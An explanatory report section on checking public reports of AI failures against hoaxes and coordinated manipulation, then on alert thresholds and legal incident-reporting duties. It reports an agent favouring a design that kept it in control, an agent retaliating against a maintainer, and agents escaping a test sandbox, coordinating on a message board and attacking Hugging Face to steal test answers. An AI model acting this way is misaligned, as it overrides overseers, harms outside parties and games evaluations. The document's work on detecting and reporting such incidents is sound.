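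## Handling fabricated reports and coordinated manipulation

A developer that searches its logs for a conversation shown in a post may find nothing because the user made it up. A regulator or journalist who can't see the logs might never learn that the conversation was fake. Seismometer data can show that an earthquake report is false, but a private chatbot conversation leaves no comparable public record, so outsiders have to judge a report by its evidence and its author. Those checks take time and also reject some true reports.

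### Misleading posts that are not lies

Many misleading posts are not meant to deceive. Most kinds of unintentionally misleading posts occur with both earthquakes and AI failures, but they are harder to clear up for AI failures.

| Kind of noise | Earthquake | AI failure |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | A passing lorry feels like a tremor | An ordinary mistake looks like a lie |
| Joke | A quip about the neighbours' party | An invented answer meant as satire |
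| Role-play | An earthquake drill | A chatbot playing a villain because the user asked it to |
| Missing context | An undated photo of a cracked wall | A screenshot that leaves out the user's instructions |
| Retelling | A memory of last year's shock | An old story about deleted files, told as new |

Copied jokes can look like a surge of news. In May 2026, after the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy announced a move to Anthropic, X users posted joke announcements that Kanye West, Pope Leo and others were joining too. Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, corrected the claim that Twitter's co-founder Jack Dorsey was joining. A filter for near-identical posts would probably remove most jokes of this kind but miss a deadpan one that nobody copied.

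Misreading is a bigger problem when the evidence is the AI system's own confession. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list a case in which an agent recommended a design that kept it in charge, then admitted to a "control bias" when the user confronted it. The recommendation is in the transcript, but the only evidence for the motive is the model's answer to an accusation. A model that agrees too readily with its users may confess to whatever they suspect. An alert should therefore omit the motive, as it should any other diagnosis.

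People can also mistake a real incident for a joke. On 31 March 2026, a release of the coding tool Claude Code exposed some of Anthropic's internal source code. A post on X passed the leak off as an April Fools' prank, using an image that looked like a Claude blog entry cut off mid-sentence. Lead Stories could not find the source of the text (*Fact Check*, 2026), and Anthropic confirmed to it on 2 April that the leak was real and due to human error. A pipeline that treated the image as genuine would have dismissed a real incident, although CNBC had reported the leak on the first day.

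### Two hoaxes that lasted minutes

Deliberate hoaxes about public places tend to be disproved quickly. At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account to report falsely that two explosions at the White House had injured the president. The post drew about 4,000 retweets in the 15 minutes before Twitter suspended the account, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). The Dow Jones index fell by more than 150 points. The AP issued a denial at 1:12 p.m., and Associated Press (2013) reported that markets had roughly recovered by about 1:13.

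On 22 May 2023, Twitter accounts spread a fake image of smoke rising near the Pentagon. The Dow fell about 80 points between 10:06 and 10:10 a.m. and had recovered by 10:13 (CNN, *‘Verified’ Twitter accounts share fake image of ‘explosion’ near Pentagon, causing confusion*, 2023). One Twitter user who had shared the image withdrew the claim after 11 minutes (Kertscher, *Fake photo used in claim that the Pentagon was attacked*, 2023). The local fire department denied the explosion just before 10:30.

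Checking the account's history would have given opposite results in the two cases. The Associated Press had nearly two million followers and a strong reputation, so a system that trusted established accounts would have accepted the 2013 post. According to The New Arab, the earliest account that the news agency AFP found sharing the Pentagon image had spread disinformation before, so its history was a useful warning. Readers might have looked instead at the blue check marks on other accounts, but Twitter was selling those marks by then, and one account with a purchased mark falsely claimed a link to Bloomberg News.

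Checking a second channel would have exposed the 2013 hoax almost immediately. The false report never appeared on the Associated Press's own news wire, as DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* points out, so a subscriber could have compared the tweet with the wire. MIT Technology Review's *More Reasons to Clean Up Tweets* (2013) doubted that volunteers checking facts online could have acted faster than the agency.

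A detector for ordinary news could therefore avoid many such hoaxes by waiting 20 or 30 minutes for a denial. Waiting would help little with a reported chatbot answer, because no eyewitness can confirm that the conversation never took place. A fake chat screenshot also offers fewer visual clues. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert, told CNN that the building and fence in the Pentagon image had structural mistakes typical of AI. A chat screenshot is mostly plain text on a plain background, and false text can look exactly like real text.

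### Trends made to order

Hoaxers can also fake the size of the reaction. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019) describes how operators pushed phrases onto Twitter's list of trending topics in Turkey. An operator used many accounts to post the same phrase at about the same time and soon deleted the posts. The phrase still trended because Twitter's trend calculation did not account for deletions.

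Researchers found more than 19,000 fake trends between June 2015 and September 2019, involving over 108,000 accounts. In the summer of 2019, fake trends made up an average of 47.5% of Turkey's daily top five and about 20% of the worldwide top ten. These fake trends came from attacks on Turkish trends, and the researchers found no clear cases when they looked for the same practice in other countries. The figures show how badly manipulation can distort a stream, but they don't estimate manipulation of complaints about AI.

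The fake trends had the steep rise that burst detectors are designed to detect. They reached the list about five minutes after the typical post, compared with a median of 63 minutes for other trends. A rule that favours sudden rises, like the USGS earthquake detector's, would have flagged the fakes more readily than other trends. Requiring several posts would not have helped either. Toretter's formula assumed that errors in different posts were independent, but if one person controls several accounts, posts after the first add no evidence.

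Recounting the posts before raising an alert would have been an easy defence, because in 71% of the cases the team could check, the operators had deleted every sampled post before the phrase began to trend. But an operator who knew about the recount could leave the posts up. Honest users delete posts too, perhaps because a screenshot reveals something private, so a pipeline should treat many deletions at once as suspicious, but not a single deletion.

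Elmas and colleagues also built a classifier with 100% precision and 98.9% recall on its test data. It worked so well because the operators filled their posts with random strings of dictionary words, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel". A language model can now write thousands of different, sensible complaints about a chatbot, so this result is unlikely to carry over.

Operators also reuse accounts, which may be a more lasting weakness. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) notes that the same accounts took part in multiple attacks. A pipeline could treat accounts as one source if they repeatedly post about the same things within the same minute. It might then undercount colleagues who all use the same faulty coding tool, but it would still register their complaint once.

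Screening for obviously fake accounts would have missed many of these. The team inspected 1,031 active accounts, and 486 seemed to belong to real people who posted original messages and talked with others. The team suspects operators had hijacked most of the 486, and 13 owners it interviewed confirmed this for their own accounts.

Deleted posts can mislead researchers years later. In September 2018, operators launched a hashtag calling for Syrians to leave Turkey, and the wider public took it up. Several academic studies attributed the hashtag to ordinary users because the posts that started it were gone. Someone counting old complaints about an AI product could likewise mistake a coordinated campaign for one that ordinary users started.

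### Predicting software attacks from a poisoned stream

The closest precedent for AI failures may be software security, where a detector also has to find a few real problems among many rumours. Sabottke, Suciu and Dumitras (2015), in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of Social Media*, used Twitter to predict which known software flaws criminals would exploit. They collected 287,717 posts from one year that mentioned a flaw by its official number. Of nearly 5,900 flaws, they found evidence of attacks for only 77, a base rate of 1.3%.

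The classifier combined the words of the posts, statistics about the accounts and facts from public databases of security flaws. Lead time was measured back from the date when the security company Symantec first had a signature for the attack, a pattern its software could recognise. At a precision of 45%, the median lead time was two days. If that median covers all the correct alerts, about half of them came at least two days early, so precision at a fixed lead time of two days was about 22%. That is still far better than the standard severity score, whose precision was below 9% at every threshold.

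Accepting more false alarms sometimes made detection faster. The detector identified attacks on Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software, three hours after the first post at 45% precision, and within ten minutes at about 25%. But Heartbleed drew more than 25,000 posts, while the median flaw drew only 14. Across all flaws, lowering precision a lot did not necessarily make detection much faster. For about a fifth of the attacks, no setting could have given early warning because the first post came after Symantec's signature for the attack.

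Sabottke and colleagues then simulated three adversaries who added false posts to the data used for training and testing.

| Adversary | What it imitates | Precision under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Nothing in particular | Above 50%, even with a million false posts |
| Word copier | The wording and number of genuine posts | Falls towards 30% |
| Full copier | Also most of the accounts' statistics | About 20% |

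These figures come from a separate test, so they are not comparable with the 45% above. The team did not measure how the attacks affected lead time. The strongest adversary needed more than 300,000 false posts, more than all the genuine posts in the data. Buying 15,000 basic accounts to send them would have cost less than $300 in 2015, although making the accounts look genuine would have cost more.

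The exploit detector kept some of its precision under attack partly because it also used databases that the adversary couldn't alter. Its task was also easier to protect because each flaw already had an official number. An adversary could make a harmless flaw look dangerous but could not invent one. There is no such official list of AI failures. One convincing fake can fool a pipeline that raises an alert on a single credible post, whereas fooling the exploit detector took many fake posts.

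Another defence was to use only trusted accounts. The team ranked users by how many of the exploited flaws they mentioned and how rarely they mentioned other flaws, then selected 4,335. Some of the best were computer repairers who posted about viruses they had found in their shops. Using only these accounts gave similar precision and would have kept out newly bought ones. Sabottke and colleagues warn that relying on a few accounts makes hijacking more damaging, as the Associated Press hoax had shown. A similar list for AI failures would also exclude most users, who may have only one serious failure to report in their lives.

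The study's results may be somewhat optimistic. Its training and test data mostly came from the same period, so the classifier could learn from flaws disclosed after the ones it was predicting. *Predicting Exploitation of Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities Using Open-Source Data* replicated key parts of earlier work of this kind and found that the choice of training and test data had inflated that work's apparent success.

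### The faked AI Overviews

In May 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries above its search results, to everyone in the United States. Some told users to put glue in pizza sauce or eat at least one rock a day. Platformer's *Google’s AI search setback* confirmed the advice about rocks. Users also shared what Google's *AI Overviews* calls "a very large number of faked screenshots", including false answers about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant.

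One fake image showed Google suggesting a jump off the Golden Gate Bridge as a remedy for depression. An early version of The New York Times' *Google's A.I. Search Errors Cause a Furor Online* (2024) treated it as real, and the newspaper corrected the article on 24 May. One post on X with this image went up at 04:01 UTC that day, according to the timestamp in its ID number. A user's public note under the post, written at 22:46 UTC and preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2024), mentions the correction. The correction therefore took up to about 19 hours from that post, compared with five minutes in 2013.

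Platformer observed that once Google was recommending that people eat rocks, almost any screenshot seemed plausible, which made fakes easy to believe. This is a particular problem for a pipeline that looks for early reports of AI failures, because fakes will be most convincing just after a launch goes wrong, when a developer most needs accurate reports.

Counting sources would not have settled whether the screenshot was fake. Google's spokeswoman, the newspaper's correction and the note on X all said it was, but the newspaper attributed this to the spokeswoman, and the note cited only the newspaper. The three statements therefore amount to one piece of evidence, from the company with the most to lose. Google was probably right, since it could presumably examine its own systems.

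Google advised people who saw a suspicious screenshot to repeat the search themselves. But the company soon made more than a dozen changes, including limits on satire and on advice from forums, so a repeated search could fail to show an answer that had been genuine. A spokeswoman told The New York Times that some examples "were doctored or that we couldn't reproduce". An investigator should separate doctored examples from those that couldn't be reproduced, because failing to reproduce an answer does not show that somebody forged it.

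Some genuine screenshots were also misleading about how many users would encounter the failure. Google said that practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots went viral, and that it had seen nonsensical searches apparently designed to produce errors. The answer was still a failure, but a search that only pranksters make exposes few people to harm. An alert could include the question with the answer so the recipient can judge how many ordinary users would ask it.

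### People posing as AI agents

Early in 2026, screenshots spread from Moltbook, a social network supposedly for AI agents only. Some seemed to show agents planning to communicate where humans couldn't read their messages. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examined the three most viral ones (The Verge, *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*). Fortune (2026) reports that two led back to people marketing AI messaging apps, while the third showed a post that did not exist. Stewart still considers AI scheming a real problem (The Verge).

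A Wired reporter posed as an agent on the site with minimal effort, according to Quartz, and got the most engaged responses to a post in which the "agent" worried about its own mortality. Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz obtained credentials that would have let anyone with some technical skill post as any agent. Nagli told Fortune (2026) that there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had written a given post.

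Even a post that an agent really wrote may not show what the agent would do unprompted. *Is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, actually real?* (The Daily Dot) explains that users could tell their agents exactly what to say. *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) quotes MIT Technology Review's description of such posts as "more puppetry than autonomy". Still, it would be an exaggeration to say that people wrote everything on Moltbook. *Moltbook hype unravels* (Business Today, 2026) says that people wrote the most dramatic posts, but the passage Schneier quotes says only that people wrote many of the viral comments.

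An investigator therefore has to establish who wrote the post and, if it was an agent, what its owner had told it to do. In the highest-scoring case on X, Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the widely used programming library matplotlib, rejected a change offered by an agent. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Its owner later shared the agent's standing instructions, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues say were not explicitly designed to produce such behaviour. This makes deliberate staging less likely, but the owner supplied the instructions and might have had reasons to leave something out.

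### Who gains from a false report, and who gains from silence

A motive doesn't prove that a report is false, but it can help an investigator decide which reports to check first.

People seeking attention are probably the most common source of fake reports. The New York Times describes users trying to outdo one another with outlandish answers from Google. Fakes made for attention are likely to be funny or shocking and to copy whatever is already going viral, so a dull report of a billing assistant's error is less likely to be fake.

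Sellers gain when a scare creates demand for their product, as with the messaging apps on Moltbook. The Turkish trends show that manipulation can also be sold as a service. Of 6,566 fake trends from 2019 that Elmas and colleagues sorted by topic, 2,131 were illicit advertisements, mostly for betting sites. One network of accounts promoted 80 trends for the main opposition party and 80 for the governing party. The content of a fake campaign may therefore reveal who paid for it without identifying who ran it.

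A rival company could benefit from making another's chatbot look dangerous, although no rival appears in the AI Overviews or Moltbook cases. A litigant may exaggerate a real failure to support a claim for damages. But court cases offer a check that social media lacks, because the defendant can dispute the evidence and the court may order the defendant to produce its logs.

Silence benefits developers, who may lose customers or face lawsuits, and businesses that have deployed a faulty system. It can also benefit users, such as an employee who broke company rules by giving an agent access to a database that the agent then deleted. A company that wants to discredit a true report can simply say that the screenshot looks doctored, which sounds more plausible after a wave of fakes. A regulator should ask for records when a developer denies a serious report, since both the denial and the report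 come from interested parties.

### What each check costs

Most work on event detection leaves checking whether reports are true to a later stage. Li and colleagues put rumour checking after detection and treat it as a component that some applications need, such as those for news agencies. For AI failures, the choice of check largely determines which kinds of report get through. The table tracks 100 credible-looking posts, 70 genuine and 30 fabricated. All its figures are invented.

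| Requirement | Genuine posts left | Fabricated posts left | Precision | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 70% | None |
| A screenshot or transcript | 56 | 28 | 67% | None if already posted |
| A shared link | 21 | 2 | 91% | None if already posted |
| An established account | 56 | 14 | 80% | Minutes |
| A second, independent witness | 4 | 1 | 80% | Up to a week |
| Convincing answers from the reporter | 35 | 3 | 92% | About two days |

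Requiring a screenshot lowers precision slightly in this example, because people who invent a failure will nearly always attach one, while some honest users won't think to. A screenshot gives a classifier more to examine but is weak evidence that a report is authentic. Shaffer Shane and colleagues instructed their model to mark down memes, promotions and implausible evidence, which should catch careless fakes better than careful ones. They also discuss a screenshot that seems to show one part of Claude trying to deceive another, but acknowledge that nobody can verify it.

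A full transcript is better than a screenshot of one answer because it shows what the user said before it. But getting a transcript may take a day or more, and a language model can write a convincing fake in seconds. Requiring transcripts also excludes people who have deleted the conversation, spoken to a voice assistant or discussed something too private to publish.

An account's history takes only minutes to check, and it would have counted against the account that spread the Pentagon image. But this check fails when somebody hijacks a trusted account, and it penalises new users, such as a parent who joins X to report what a chatbot told a child. It also requires investigators to see who is posting. To protect privacy, Shaffer Shane and colleagues removed usernames and IDs before surfacing posts for review, but a reviewer who sees only the text couldn't notice that the author sells a messaging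 app. A separate program could check the account and pass only a warning to the reviewer.

Counting only independent sources protects well against one person with many accounts, but requiring two such sources would discard most reports of isolated failures. A milder rule would count linked accounts as one source without requiring a second. This would keep lone reports and stop a campaign from looking like a surge.

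### What a shared link proves

Shared links seem to offer the best trade-off in the table, since they remove almost all the fakes without delay. Shaffer Shane and colleagues make the stronger claim that such links "cannot be doctored or faked". This is reasonable as a claim about the text, which the developer's own website displays, but a link is weaker evidence that a failure occurred.

A report can be misleading even when every word on the shared page is authentic. For example, the page might show a user asking for help with a headache and a chatbot recommending a dangerous dose, but not the settings in which the user had earlier told the chatbot to play a reckless doctor in a novel. This can happen without anyone lying, because the user may have forgotten the setting or may not know that the page leaves it out.

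A user can also choose which conversation to share. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer once in 200 attempts, someone who tries 200 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. A link to that answer proves that the failure can happen, but a reader might wrongly conclude that it happens often. The investigator should ask how many attempts the user made and whether any custom instructions or saved memories were active.

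The developer controls the evidence because it runs the website, and it may benefit if the incident isn't publicized. A page might disappear because the user deleted it, it broke a content rule or the developer wanted it gone, and an outsider may not be able to tell which. Saving a copy when the alert goes out takes almost no effort, but the copy is easier to dispute than the live page was.

Preferring links also changes which failures a pipeline finds. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accepted screenshots partly because screenshots can capture agents working outside a chatbot's window. A coding agent that wipes a folder on a user's computer may leave a log but no page to link to. A pipeline that accepted only links would lose many of these reports, including some of the most damaging, while keeping reports of strange chatbot answers. It would be better to give reports with links higher priority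 than to reject those without them.

### Asking the person who posted

Contacting the reporter is slower but can recover much of what a link leaves out. An investigator can ask for the time of the conversation, the product version, the earlier instructions and permission for the developer to look up the exchange. Someone who invented the story can invent these details too, but the developer can check a precise time and account name. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest contacting reporters as an extra safeguard for uses that need more certainty.

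This check misses people who don't answer strangers, fear their employer or have died. It may also favour confident, technical users, who can supply version numbers more easily than a frightened teenager can. An unanswered message should therefore leave a report unverified, not mark it as false. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point to a precedent in drug safety, Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which accepts patients' own reports of reactions to medicines although nobody can fully confirm each one.

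## Setting alert thresholds for developers and regulators

A developer that can check its logs should act on weaker evidence than a regulator. If a regulator sends a letter about a post that turns out to be a joke, lawyers on both sides may waste days on it.

### When an alert is worth sending

Let *p* be the probability that a report is real, *B* the benefit of a timely alert about a real incident, and *C* the cost of an alert about a false one. Sending no alert counts as zero. The expected value of an alert is then

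*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

which is positive when

*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

The threshold depends only on the ratio between *B* and *C*, so the units don't matter. Suppose a true alert is worth 50 to either recipient, and a false one means a loss of 1 for the developer's triage desk, the team that makes the first check. The desk should then act on any report whose chance of being real is above 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. If a false alert means a loss of 20 for the regulator, the regulator's threshold is 20 ÷ 70, or about 29%. A report with a 10% chance of being real is worth sending to the developer, where its expected value is 4.1, but not to the regulator, where it is −13.

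These costs and benefits are invented, and *B* varies a lot with the harm that an alert could prevent.

| Benefit of a true alert | Developer's threshold (*C* = 1) | Regulator's threshold (*C* = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (a billing error) | 9% | 67% |
| 50 (lost files) | 2% | 29% |
| 500 (a possible death) | 0.2% | 4% |

A regulator that applied a 29% threshold to every report would open too many inquiries into billing errors and too few into possible deaths. The pipeline therefore has to estimate how serious a report is as well as how likely it is to be true.

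A 2% threshold is the lowest chance of being real at which the desk should open a report, so the share of all alerts that are real can be much higher than 2%. If the desk opens 10 reports with a 90% chance of being real, 20 with a 30% chance and 100 with a 3% chance, it can expect 18 real incidents among 130 alerts, a precision of 14%.

The rule works only if *p* is a probability. The scores from 0 to 9 that Shaffer Shane and colleagues' model gave to posts on X are not probabilities, but reviewers could convert them by checking a sample of posts at each score. If 40 out of 100 posts with a score of 5 are genuine, a new post with that score has a *p* of about 40%. Reviewers would have to repeat this check regularly, because a wave of fakes after a troubled launch would reduce the share of genuine posts at the same score.

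### Delay and staff time

The benefit of an alert usually shrinks with time, so a recipient who waits for better evidence loses some of it. Suppose a report has a 20% chance of being real, and a check will show by tomorrow whether it is. If *B* halves to 25 by then, waiting loses 0.2 × 25 = 5 on average. But waiting also avoids acting on a false report, which saves the developer 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 on average and the regulator 0.8 × 20 = 16. The developer should therefore act today, and the regulator should wait because its saving is greater than the loss of 5.

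With a slow-moving fault, where a day's delay lowers *B* from 50 to 49, the loss from waiting is only 0.2, and even the developer does slightly better by waiting. This assumes that the check is free and always gives an answer. For an isolated failure, a second witness may never appear, and then waiting lowers *B* without raising *p*.

Thresholds should also rise as a report ages. Once *B* has fallen from 50 to 10, the developer's threshold is 9% and the regulator's is 67%. If the developer has already fixed the fault and told everyone affected, *B* is close to zero and another alert is pointless, however likely the report is to be true.

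Staff time also limits the number of alerts. A team that can't review every report above its threshold should rank them by expected value per hour of work rather than by probability. The table compares three invented reports, each with a false-alert penalty of 1.

| Report | *p* | *B* | Time to check | Expected value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing error, with an account number | 90% | 10 | 10 minutes | 53 |
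| Dangerous medical advice | 20% | 200 | 1 hour | 39 |
| Billing error, no details | 90% | 10 | 1 hour | 9 |

Ranking the reports by probability would put both billing errors ahead of the medical advice, even though an hour spent on the medical report is worth more than four times an hour spent on the vague billing complaint.

A full queue raises the threshold in practice. If the least valuable report the desk has time to check is worth 4, and all checks take equally long, an ordinary report with a *B* of 50 has to be about 10% likely before it is worth opening, up from 2%. A company that says it investigates every credible report may therefore apply a much higher threshold than it intended because it has hired too few people.

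### A pipeline with four tiers

Since the thresholds differ so much, one pipeline can serve several recipients, starting with the checks that need the fewest resources. In the public tier, a false warning has an assumed penalty of 200, partly because people might stop taking a medicine or ignore the next warning.

| Tier | Cost of a false alert | Acts above | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | Almost nothing | Almost any *p* | Save the post and its evidence, and look for similar ones |
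| Developer's triage desk | 1 | 2% | Search the logs |
| Regulator | 20 | 29% | Ask the developer for records |
| Public | 200 | 80% | Publish a warning |

The archive keeps reports that are too weak to act on. If five similar ones arrive from unconnected people over three months, the pipeline can re-evaluate them together.

The regulator should receive reports directly from the pipeline instead of relying on the developer to pass them on, because a developer has a reason to withhold embarrassing failures and may not look very hard for them.

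Some proposals would skip tiers for the gravest cases. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* lists assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and loss of developer control. It proposes escalating these immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm, because there is little time to intervene. The threshold rule gives a similar answer if *B* is very large. With a *B* of 2,000, the regulator should act at about 1%. But the threshold never reaches zero, and claims that an AI has escaped attract hoaxers, so even these reports need a quick check of the poster and the evidence.

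### One report, from post to regulator

At 9:00 on a Monday, somebody might post a screenshot of a chatbot recommending four times the usual dose of a heart medicine, and write that their father followed the advice and is now in hospital.

By 9:05 the pipeline has saved the post and estimated a 10% chance that it is genuine. That is high enough to alert the developer but not the regulator. An engineer starts looking for the conversation, but the screenshot shows no time or account name, so the engineer asks the user for a link.

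The user posts a shared link publicly at 9:40. In the invented figures used earlier to compare checks, 30% of genuine posts and about 7% of fabricated ones came with a shared link, so a link multiplies the odds by 4.5. The odds were 1 to 9 (a probability of 10%) and are now 1 to 2 (33%). This is above the regulator's threshold, so it contacts the company. If the regulator had valued preventing a hospital admission at 200 instead of 50, its threshold would have been 9%, and it would have acted on the first post.

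At 11:00 the engineer finds the conversation in the logs. Nobody had told the chatbot to play a character, and the same wrong dose appears in 40 other conversations. The developer blocks answers about that medicine by noon. The developer can now be almost certain that the chatbot gave the advice, but still has to find out whether the father took that dose and whether it made him ill. An alert that combined these questions into one probability would overstate what the developer knows. The developer can fix the chatbot without all the answers, but may need some of them to decide whether it has a legal duty to report.

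### The duties such a pipeline serves

In the European Union, finding that conversation would probably start a deadline. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how they can do so. Under the code, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted as *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories commit to report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The time allowed depends on the harm:

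- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights

Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved in the incident. If the Monday case counts as serious harm to health, the company has until Tuesday two weeks later to file its first report. That report must cover the dates of the incident, the harm, the chain of events and what the company has done. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

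The deadlines also apply if a company suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm, so it can't wait for proof. The code doesn't define "reasonable likelihood" as a percentage. A 2% chance that the model caused the harm justifies checking the logs but presumably doesn't trigger a report, so a developer should record the decision to investigate separately from the decision to report.

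Measure 9.1 of the code commits signatories to review sources of information about serious incidents, including "posts on social media", police and media reports, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users and other outsiders about any direct reporting channels. The measure doesn't specify which platforms to read, how often to read them, or how strong a report has to be before somebody investigates it. A company could search X once a month and argue that it had complied, but it would find most failures too late to do much about them.

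Article 73 of the AI Act covers providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in medical devices or recruitment. They must report serious incidents to national authorities, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them, but within ten days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. More companies will have this duty as the EU phases in its rules for high-risk systems.

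American state laws cover fewer kinds of incidents. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most capable ("frontier") models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". The limit falls to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, which will take effect at the beginning of 2027, allow 72 hours but define an incident in essentially the same way as California's law.

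| Rule | Who reports | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most powerful general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days |
| SB 53, California | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
| RAISE Act, New York (from 2027) | Frontier developers | 72 hours |
| SB 315, Illinois (from 2027) | Frontier developers | 72 hours |

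The chatbot's wrong dose would probably fall outside California's *SB 53*, which is aimed at stolen model weights, loss of control, deception by a model and catastrophes. A state official could still hear about it, because *SB 53* requires the Governor's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for the public, as well as developers, to report critical safety incidents. The law also lets the office designate federal rules or guidance with reporting standards at least as strict, which could eventually spare companies from reporting the same event twice.

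No comparable federal law exists yet. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that the task force then assigned a defence official to design a process for this. Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report when an AI agent breaks out of its restrictions.

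The most detailed federal text is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA that introduced the concept of a control incident. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The guidance lists ten practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents, including notifying the government and coordinating with affected parties. The agencies define a near miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". This would include many cases that users post, such as an agent that starts to delete a folder without permission and stops only because the user unplugs the computer.

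Under the federal definition, an agent's action counts as uninstructed only if neither its operator nor an attacker told it to act, which makes screenshots harder to classify. If hidden text on a malicious web page tells an agent to delete files, the deletion isn't primarily a control incident, but the user's screenshot may look exactly like a screenshot of one. A pipeline that serves these practices therefore has to check what the agent had been reading.

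### The incentive not to look

A reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of a fault can reward it for becoming aware late. Suppose two developers have the same fault, which starts hurting people on day 0, and each must report it within 15 days of learning about it. One reads public posts, finds the fault on day 2 and has until day 17 to report it, while the other doesn't read them, learns of the fault from a newspaper on day 60 and has until day 75. Both meet the deadline, but over a year the first company will find more incidents and file more reports, so its products may look more dangerous.

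Reviewing a post also creates a record that wouldn't exist if nobody had opened it. A triage desk with a 2% threshold will open and dismiss many reports, some of which will turn out to be true. In a lawsuit, those dismissed reports can look like warnings that the company ignored.

Suppose the company's lawyers estimate that every report the desk opens, true or false, adds 5 to the company's expected legal costs. A true alert is then worth 45 instead of 50, and a false one costs 6 instead of 1. Under the threshold rule, the desk's threshold rises from 2% to 6 ÷ 51, or about 12%. The desk would not have opened the report about the heart medicine, at 10%, until the user posted the link.

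Companies also have reasons to monitor public posts. Measure 9.1 commits signatories to look for incidents, so a company that never reads public posts breaks that commitment even if it meets every deadline. Harm can also continue while a fault goes unnoticed, so a company that finds one after 60 days may face many more injured customers than one that finds it after two days.

A law could count the reporting deadline from when a company should have known about an incident, instead of from when it did. A company that doesn't monitor social media would then gain no extra time. But a regulator would have to decide which of millions of posts should have alerted the company, and the right post looks obvious in hindsight. Cautious companies might respond by reporting every rumour, which would use up the regulator's staff time.

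A smaller change would be to require companies to report the date they became aware of an incident. The EU code already requires the incident's start date in the first report, but not the date of awareness. With both dates, the AI Office could compare how long companies took to notice their failures, and those that noticed quickly would get some credit. Some start dates would be only rough estimates.

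### Safe harbours and their critics

Companies might report sooner if reporting carried less legal risk. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes safe harbours that would protect developers from legal liability arising from their participation in a reporting scheme. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends piloting such arrangements to encourage candid and early reports. In the example above, a safe harbour that removed the extra legal cost would return the desk's threshold to 2%.

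Existing rules offer weaker protection. Signatories of the EU code recognise that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, and SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. Neither rule prevents a prosecutor or an injured customer from suing over the incident itself.

The main objection is that somebody has to bear the loss. If reporting an incident gave the developer immunity, the family of the man in hospital could lose its claim for damages. A narrower safe harbour could keep the report out of court and let the family sue using other evidence. But much of the best evidence would be in the company's logs, so the family would also need a right to obtain those. The protection would then be worth less to the company, which might go back to keeping quiet.

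A safe harbour can also attract late or trivial reports. A company might report a failure only when a journalist calls, months after learning of it, or file hundreds of minor reports in case one of them later matters. Lawmakers could limit protection to reports made within the deadline and before the incident became public. Someone would then have to establish when the company first knew, a difficulty the deadlines already create.

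Even a well-designed safe harbour only removes a penalty for looking for incidents, and a company that doesn't look has no use for that protection. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also suggests a bond-like scheme in which developers pay money in advance and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. A regulator could treat a developer's failure to notice incidents that outsiders easily found as a sign of bad faith. A narrow safe harbour combined with an enforceable duty to monitor seems more promising than either alone, although neither proposal comes with evidence of how AI companies would respond.

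### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test measured the models' hacking skills, and OpenAI had reduced some of the usual safeguards for it. Mission Local reports that the agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet, left messages for one another on a message board, and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

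Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. According to Mission Local, OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May.

The public learned of the agents' role because OpenAI disclosed it. Paubox's *OpenAI says its AI agent drove Hugging Face breach* describes OpenAI's statement as turning the story from a breach at an AI platform into a warning about agents, which suggests that the breach was already public. In August OpenAI published a technical report, and outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research published their own. The investigators had agreed to cover only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July and not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or response had worked, so they could not establish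 what the company could have learned from the signs in May.

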